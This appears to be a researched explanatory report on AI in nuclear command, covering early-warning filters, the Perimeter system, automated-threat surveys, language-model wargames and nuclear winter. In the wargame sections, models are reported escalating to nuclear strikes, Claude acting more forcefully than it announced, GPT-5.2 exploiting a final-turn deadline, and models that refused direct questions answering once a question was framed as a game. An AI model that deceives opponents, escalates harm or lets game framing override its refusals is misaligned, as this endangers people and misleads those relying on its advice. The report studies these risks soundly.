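Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on a given day is one in a million. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a serious false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. When an alarm comes, the chance that it is real is:

*0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%*

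Now suppose an AI filter removes 99 out of every 100 false alarms and no real ones:

*0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.000001) ≈ 50%*

The filter has made the world safer by cutting false alarms to one every 2,700 years. But any alarm that gets through is as likely to be false as real, and officers who have never seen a false alarm could have a strong automation bias.

If the leader believes during a crisis that the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, an alarm from the old, unfiltered system would be about 91% likely to be real. American analysts take the political situation into account, which helps them dismiss a false alarm in quiet times but could make them believe one during a war.

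A second independent sensor greatly reduces this danger. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both would give one on the same day only once in a million days. Merging the two feeds in one AI program could weaken that protection, because a single software fault might make both seem to show an attack. It would be safer to run any AI filter alongside the separate feeds, so that officers can see any disagreement.

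### Bad advice in a real crisis

An AI system could also contribute to a launch by convincing leaders that an attack is coming, even if it never reports a false missile. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an official American review later found that Soviet officials fed the program selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Its biased estimates contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

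People caused the bias by choosing the data, and Soviet leaders might have been just as frightened without a computer. But the program could make their suspicion look like the result of an independent calculation. A modern system would draw on far more data, but the extra data would help only if it included evidence against an attack. Intelligence services are supposed to look for signs of danger, and they have less reason to record that nothing unusual happened at a rival's bases.

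An automated estimate could also reinforce itself. Suppose software rates the risk of attack as high, and a government puts its bombers on alert. The rival sees this and puts its own bombers on alert, which the software then counts as further evidence of an attack. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but they may remember that their own side moved first.

By 2019, the United States had begun to develop a decision-support tool for presidents. Chambers and colleagues regarded this as an improvement, because a president in a nuclear crisis would have relied on a voice or video call, while presidents facing a hurricane get sophisticated forecasts. A clear map would indeed be easier to follow than a hurried conversation. But in Blair's timeline, the briefing on threat and options takes about a minute. If the screen shows "attack probable" but not that the radars have found nothing, the president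 may never learn that there was any doubt.

Which options the software puts first matters just as much. A president can always decide to wait, but a list of strike plans ranked by expected damage may not include waiting. Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend in simulated crises. Even a model that never recommended a nuclear strike could mislead a president by describing the enemy's intentions with too much confidence.

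### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

A country has a second strike if it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. To preserve this ability, states put missiles on submarines and on trucks that keep moving. If AI could find these launchers, a rival might hope to destroy them all in one attack. The threatened country might then launch its weapons before it lost them.

Tracking missile submarines still looks very difficult. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no credible threat to American missile submarines on patrol, and that Russia would have to get dramatically better at tracking them to pose one. Their assessment predates today's AI. Better software can pick out a faint engine noise in hours of sonar recordings, but only if a sensor recorded it.

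The attacker also has to find almost every submarine. Suppose a country has 10 at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one:

*chance of destroying all 10 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%*

To have a 90% chance of destroying all the submarines, the attacker would need about a 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacks would also have to be nearly simultaneous, because the first explosion would warn the other submarines. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

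Trucks are easier to find, since satellites and drones can photograph them. The delay between the photograph and the strike then matters a great deal. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 20 km:

*after 30 minutes: π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square kilometres*

*after 5 minutes: π × 3.3² ≈ 35 square kilometres*

Roads and terrain make the real search area smaller, but finding the truck sooner has a similar effect. Software that finds it in minutes could shrink the area by a factor of 36. The war with Iran suggests that mobile launchers are still hard to find. American forces had Maven and controlled the air for weeks, yet Iran kept launching missiles throughout the campaign. Those missiles carried conventional warheads, so the Americans could tolerate missing some launchers, but an attacker who missed one nuclear launcher might lose a city.

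The greatest danger is probably to small arsenals with few submarines, such as North Korea's. Chambers and colleagues note that experts disagree about how many of China's weapons would survive a disarming attack. China is building more, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a projection that its arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads today to around 1,500 by 2035. Building more missiles makes a disarming attack harder. A government with less money might instead keep its missiles ready to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital.

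A government might take these steps even if the tracking technology doesn't work, because it can't inspect a rival's software and may be too cautious to assume the rival is bluffing. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to plan unpredictable routes or design better decoys, but they might not trust their decoys enough to take missiles off alert.

### Perimeter and the case for a "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic answer to the same fear. The system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, may still be active in some form. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked like this:

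1. Soviet officials switched the system on.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

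That officer still had to take the final step. Schwartz and Horowitz call the machine semi-autonomous because it automated only the transfer of authority. But the officer would have received this authority without any order from above, when sensors indicated a nuclear explosion and no leader could be reached. Refusing to launch in those circumstances would have taken unusual independence.

Perimeter could in principle have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether the alarm is real. The system also needed an actual explosion, so neither a faulty chip nor a reflection off a cloud could have triggered it alone. The danger was that a nuclear accident or a single limited strike would coincide with a breakdown in communications.

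In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American counterpart based on AI. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones might destroy the American leadership before it could respond. On this argument, an automatic system would guarantee retaliation, so an enemy who knew about it would have no reason to attack.

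That argument is weaker because the United States has submarines that could retaliate after a first strike, so it doesn't depend on missiles that an enemy could destroy in minutes. The law also names successors to a dead president. The remaining weakness is communication, since a surviving submarine still needs an order. More robust radio links would address this. Another option is to give commanders launch authority in advance, as presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. That has its own dangers, but a commander can at least ask whether the situation makes sense.

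AI would also add problems that Perimeter didn't have. Engineers can read the rules of a simple system, but they have a much harder time seeing why a machine-learning program reached its answer. There is also no record of a real nuclear war to train it on. Someone who hacked the system might be able to start a war, or prevent retaliation by making the system register the leaders as still alive.

### Would an automated threat make others back down?

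Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a state could also use automation for blackmail. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would probably be suicidal. Automating the launch could make such a threat easier to believe, because nobody would have to decide to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating the launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

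A survey experiment in Britain tested the idea. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's warning sensors detected such an attack.

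The first study had 800 members of the public, and the second about 1,060. In both, each person read one version of the explicit threat, chosen at random. The third had 117 members of parliament, who read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 percentage points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, no significant difference |
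| Support for defying the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | About 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, no significant difference |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz) summarizes the findings as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first study clearly found both effects. The second used milder wording, without the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, and found only that the threats were more credible. The MPs became more willing to back down, although they didn't think a launch was more likely.

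That last result is odd, but Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, because nobody can bargain with a machine. The MPs may also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about 10 or 11 people, so another group might give a noticeably different figure.

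The experiment also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. Respondents in the first study read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on. A real government would have to prove this to its enemies, who might suspect a hidden off switch. Even with that confirmation, 42–47% of respondents supported defying Russia. The results are a reason to take automated blackmail seriously, but they don't show that any leader would accept the risk of building such a system.

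### Better warning, better links

AI could lower the risk of a launch even if humans still make every decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several uses in early warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or detect when a sensor starts giving strange readings.

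Filters that catch false alarms may be the safest of these. Flagging a sensor as probably broken encourages officers to check it, and if the filter is wrong they lose a little time, whereas a program that reports an attack puts pressure on the president. A filter could also dismiss a real attack, but a country whose submarines can retaliate later doesn't lose everything when a warning comes late.

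AI could also help protect communications. Schwartz and Horowitz mention software that searches a country's own nuclear command network for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. If leaders trust that a launch order will still get through after an attack, they have less reason to send it early. The software would need strict limits, because a hacker who gained access to it could learn the network's weaknesses.

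There is little public information about what is in use in 2026. Agahi describes the American warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. In September the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. These plans are for warning and analysis, and they don't show that AI recommends nuclear options to a president, let alone that it can launch anything. The United States, China, Britain and France have publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

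The Space Force could test a warning filter on recordings of old false alarms, including the 1979 test data, mixed with simulated attacks. It should publish at least the filter's error rate for each. Simulated attacks can only include what the engineers expect an enemy to do, so even a perfect score would be a poor reason to remove the officer who can telephone the radar station.

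## Do language models escalate when they play the leaders in a crisis?

There is no public record of a language model advising a government in a nuclear crisis, so researchers test the models in invented crises. In some tests, a model plays a national leader against another model. In others, it only recommends one course of action. The results vary widely, even for the same model.

### The first tests, in 2024

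In a wargame by Rivera and colleagues (2024), one language model at a time played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the design, write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear moves were rare, though they occurred with most of the models. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer.

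Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than people. But the original paper, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), says only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change with the scenario.

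### A tournament between three models

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

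A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the crisis and how far it could trust its opponent's signals.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions at once, and the side with the more forceful action generally gained territory.
5. If an action was at the nuclear level, the program sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

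The models chose from 30 options. Payne gave each option a number for his analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, from an announcement to a threat against the enemy's forces |
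| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one on a military target to a series |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

A game ended when one side led by five points of territory, surrendered or ran out of time, or when both chose all-out nuclear war. The rules included no negotiated settlement that both sides could count as a success.

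Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in roughly three-quarters of their turns, and Gemini did so in half. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 on the scale were more forceful than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Some of Claude's written reasons support this interpretation, including one that described a sudden escalation as exploiting the opponent's expectation of restraint.

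### What does the 95% count?

Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, which is the 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Some of the press took this figure to mean nuclear strikes. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reported that at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20 of the 21 matches, and Live Science used the headline *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

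Payne's own wording supports this reading. He also gives 95% as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", and he repeated it in the university's press release. But this second figure counts every action with a value of 450 or more, including the threat to destroy cities and the final warning, neither of which involves an explosion. Payne mentions three times when a side made such a threat without the earlier nuclear strike that his scoring rules require for full weight. Even if each came from a different game in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, 17 of the 21 games would still have had a strike. So the press probably overstated the number, but not by much.

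| Share of the model's games in which it reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear signal (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| A threat to cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

A game counts towards these percentages even if the model reached the level only once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, points out that no model chose options at the tactical level or above in more than 11% of its actions. The figures also include actions that the accident rule had made more extreme.

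### Three nuclear wars, one of them chosen

All-out nuclear war happened in three of the games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy attack. The accident rule caused the other two. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning in one game and a series of nuclear strikes in the other, and the program raised both choices to 1000, the level for all-out nuclear war.

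The chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15% for each action at the nuclear level, depending on how risky the model had judged the situation. Those chances add up quickly. A model that makes ten nuclear-level choices with a 10% risk each time has a 65% chance of at least one accident:

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65*

According to the forum post, there were 46 accidents in the tournament. Its main objection is that accidents could only escalate, by one to three steps, even though a lost order or a failed weapon could also make an attack weaker than intended. In the two games that ended in nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had no later turn to explain that it had not meant to go so far.

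This is a fair objection to saying that GPT-5.2 "chose" nuclear war twice, but it doesn't make the original choices harmless. A leader who orders several nuclear strikes risks losing control of the war, and the accident rule is a crude way to represent that risk. The real chance of such an accident is unknown, so we can't tell from the tournament how often a limited nuclear strike would lead to all-out war.

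### GPT-5.2 and the last turn

Nine games had no deadline, and the models knew only that there was a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with deadlines. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is halfway between a threat to cities and a final warning. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one.

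In one of those games, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The rules help to explain this. Nothing that happens after the last turn affects the score, so a strike on that turn gains territory without retaliation. A real government would still have to live with the consequences after a mining permit expired. The result is more worrying as evidence of how wording affects a model's decisions. If an officer tells a model that a decision must come by midnight and that delay means defeat, the model may act as if nothing after midnight matters.

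Payne used different scenarios in the two groups, so it is hard to tell how much the deadlines contributed. One deadline scenario included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and another included an instruction to consider all options because the nation's survival was at stake. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the story. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first of these scenarios when nobody enforced the deadline. That is the right comparison, but he gives no numbers for it. The cleanest test would run the same scenario many times and change only the sentence about the deadline.

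### Why did no model concede?

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, about 7% of their choices.

Payne finds this alarming and suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scenarios described concessions in much the same way. In one, backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another it would bring a wave of challenges around the world. Conceding also meant losing territory, and only territory counted towards victory. The models were therefore partly following their instructions when they refused to concede.

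The rules did not force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself, in a different scenario, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

Threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after actions at the nuclear level, including signals, and 14% or 18% of the time after actions at the tactical level or above, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses. The models had instructions to win, so these figures are weak evidence about how a frightened president would respond.

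### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

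About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. The model recommended one of five actions to a country's leaders: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. There was no opponent to beat and no score.

The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9%. Threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

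A model that was cautious on one subject was not always cautious on others. Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, but in the arms control scenarios it refused to cooperate 69% of the time. When asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should try to get them, nearly every model almost always answered no.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat or strike each time someone asks the same question:

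*no nuclear option in one run: 80%*

*no nuclear option in five runs: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%*

*at least one nuclear option in ten runs: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%*

An officer who asks the model once will probably think it is cautious, but if ten officers ask separately, at least one will probably get a nuclear option. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency alone doesn't make a model safe.

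The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since a quarter of the answers for China in a small follow-up test mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But military staffs often ask what an enemy will do next, and if a model exaggerates North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons, American officers could mistake a bluff for preparations to attack.

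### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 was used in both tests and in the one by Touchent, a researcher at Sorbonne University. In Touchent's test, it had to win a board game against a country without nuclear weapons.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions | Under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
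| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against an enemy that can't retaliate | 100% of answers |

In Payne's rows, nuclear use again includes threats to cities. Even so, the same model went from almost never resorting to nuclear use to always doing so, so no single percentage can describe its willingness to use nuclear weapons.

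Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. An average game in the tournament lasted about 16 turns and contained 32 choices, 16 by each side. If every choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independent of the others, then nearly half of all games would include one:

*1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48*

A strike by one side makes a strike by the other more likely, so the choices are not independent. That would matter less in the benchmark, where each answer is separate and no model responds to another's last move.

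The goal also differed. Payne's models had to win, and more forceful actions gained ground, while the models in the benchmark only had to recommend a course of action. Jensen and colleagues then added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear options by about eight percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

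The list of options also affects how models answer. The benchmark gave them no way to ask for more information, consult allies or make a conditional offer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the answers on escalation, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. In the arms-control sample, they rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. In some of the main test's refusals to cooperate, models may therefore have been willing to cooperate on other terms.

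The benchmark is closer to a staff officer asking for a recommendation, while the tournament is closer to a long crisis in which each side responds to the other. A real staff might ask for advice every hour for a week. That would combine features of both, so neither result is enough on its own to predict what a model would advise.

### Can users make a model more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter tried two simple methods in the wargame that Rivera's team designed. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each country's actions from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran the game ten times with each method.

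One method was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The other was to add a short instruction to the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
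| Think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also reduced the number of nuclear actions to zero. That sounds more impressive than it is, because there were only about six in all ten of the original games:

*0.08 per country × 8 countries × 10 games ≈ 6*

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The results show that careless prompting makes escalation worse than it needs to be. But the results come from one small model in games that began without a crisis, and the score did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would score very well. The score also leaves out whether an attack would be lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tries to cover this by adding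 measures of legal and moral risk to Rivera's method.

Lowering the temperature also makes a model repeat its most likely answer. If that answer is bad, officers will see it every time and may mistake the repetition for confidence.

### Asking in Japanese

Touchent tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. Nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a fictional contest with Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent asked each model 30 times in each language, with Alpha losing, level or already winning.

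| Model and situation | Launched in English | Launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% |

In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet, the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about how to reason, it had launched in 40% of runs, so the seemingly neutral instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

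Touchent suggests that reasoning in Japanese draws on a vocabulary shaped by the atomic bombings. Claude Sonnet used moral language more often in Japanese. In the English runs where it was already winning, it launched in one of 13 answers with moral words and 11 of 17 without them. But a model produces its reasons and its decision together, so this doesn't show that the words caused the restraint. Claude also translated the prompts, which may have affected the results, though Gemini Pro translated none of them and showed the same pattern.

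Using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches, since five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Launches were sometimes more common in other languages than in English. When Gemini Pro was winning, it launched in 53% of runs in English and 100% in French and Portuguese. Allies who use the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis, and each might assume that the other had received the same advice.

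When Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, several models refused to answer, especially Claude Sonnet, but they all answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Games may therefore make models look more willing to use nuclear weapons than they would be if asked directly. But military planners also run games, so they could remove the same safeguard without noticing.

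### From a game to a real staff

In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) doesn't expect anyone to give a language model control of nuclear weapons. He is more concerned about models that help people make decisions, including combat decisions well below the nuclear level. Armed forces already have language models in their targeting software, and policy analysts use them to simulate crises. For a brief on American nuclear posture, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, had GPT-5.1 run each scenario 100 times while changing assumptions such as how united the allies were. That can show how much the result depends on those assumptions. But every run shares whatever bias the model and its instructions have, so 100 runs are not equivalent to the opinions of 100 experts.

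For a real military staff, the models' predictions may matter as much as their choices. In the tournament, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were within 50 points in 66% of cases, GPT-5.2's in 59% and Gemini's in 51%. Fifty points covers several steps at the bottom of Payne's scale but less than one step in a nuclear exchange. Some of the worst errors came just before a strike. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it did and predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation, moments before GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes. The pattern Gemini described was real, so an officer who read the forecast might have had no reason to doubt it.

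None of the games shows how an officer would respond to the model's recommendation. The officer might reject a reckless one at once, or ask for a second opinion from someone who had used the same model. The games also can't give the probability of a nuclear war, because the people who wrote the scenarios decided how desperate the crisis was, what counted as winning and how many of the options were nuclear.

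Comparing the models with people could settle part of the argument. Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team did not run their tests on human players, and Lamparth's comparison used older models and no nuclear options. The players in the CSIS crisis games sometimes looked for ways to slow the crisis down, but they faced a different crisis with different rules. People may also be bolder in a game than in life, so governments' record of not using nuclear weapons since 1945 is not a fair standard for a model in a simulation.

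Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting answers to their scenarios from a wide range of experts, because experts disagree. They also want organisations to test the complete system that a staff will use, including its instructions, documents and tools, since it may behave differently from the model alone. A military could do both in an exercise by giving half of its planning teams the model and the other half only the usual reports. It could then compare how often the two groups proposed a nuclear threat, how well they predicted the other side's next move, and how often they asked for more time.

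## Could military AI lead to human extinction?

Human extinction means that nobody survives anywhere. A nuclear launch, whether it began with a software error or a president's choice, would cause extinction only if much more went wrong afterward. The same is true of swarms of cheap autonomous weapons, and of an AI system that escapes human control and turns military systems against people. Each of these routes to extinction requires several conditions to hold, and the evidence is much better for some conditions than for others.

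### From a launch to a famine

For a nuclear war that AI helped to start, the chain looks like this:

1. AI contributes to a launch that would not otherwise have happened, for example through a false warning.
2. The war grows until hundreds or thousands of warheads have exploded over cities.
3. The burning cities send enough soot into the stratosphere to darken and cool the Earth for years.
4. Harvests fail almost everywhere, and people can't replace the lost food.
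5. The survivors die too, including those in countries that nobody bombed.

The third condition depends on the theory of nuclear winter. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere is above the rain clouds. Soot that gets there can stay for years because it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further.

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) describes simulations of the soot's effects on climate, crops and fisheries. The table shows estimates from 2022 by Xia, Robock and other researchers. A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

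| War | Warheads on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

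In the largest war, temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 15°C, and crops provide about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. Famine threatens about 15 times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of those at risk live in places that no warhead hit.

These figures depend heavily on what people do after the war. They come from a model in which countries stop trading food and farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Better cooperation would save lives, but the model also leaves out the loss of fuel, fertiliser, transport and public order, which would cause more deaths. In a newer estimate with different assumptions, Robock and colleagues put famine deaths from the largest war at about 6 billion, and they think current models probably understate the harm.

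### Would the soot rise high enough?

Researchers largely agree that this much soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about whether burning cities would put it there.

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain could remove it, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter. When they instead started with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 km, they got about as much cooling as the earlier studies, so their climate model wasn't the main source of the disagreement. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020)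 also traces the dispute to assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

Critics object that the Los Alamos team simulated a dry plume of smoke, which left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses. Simulated smoke rises much higher when researchers include that heat, at least if the fires are intense enough to form a firestorm.

The effect on the climate also depends on how much fuel burns. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues simulated this in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). When the fires burned 10 kilograms of material per square metre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and the planet did not cool. At 160 kilograms, with 100 firestorms at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. It affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Nobody has good figures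 for how much would burn in a modern city, where concrete and rubble could smother some fires.

According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in an aggressive nuclear posture affects their scientists' judgement. That is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, but it isn't evidence about how high soot rises. Wagman's team worked at a weapons laboratory, Livermore, and still found that firestorms with enough fuel could cool the Earth.

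The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, examined each step from the war plan to the harvest. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next, with especially large gaps in what scientists know about urban fires and human behaviour. The review did no modelling of its own and did not estimate deaths, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

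The committee also proposed smaller wars for future studies. Its largest has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the bottom row of the table. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, that war would produce:

*150 × (2,000 ÷ 4,400) ≈ 68 million tonnes*

This figure is rough, because the amount of soot also depends on the targets and the size of the warheads. But it is still more than the soot from the larger war between India and Pakistan, which leaves 2.5 billion people without food.

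The number of cities that would burn in a nuclear war may depend more on leaders' choices now than it did in the Cold War. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes that the world's arsenals once held 70,000 weapons, far more than there were military targets, so attacks on cities were almost certain. Today there are about 12,000 weapons. A United Nations panel is due to publish a new study of the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

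### Who would still be alive?

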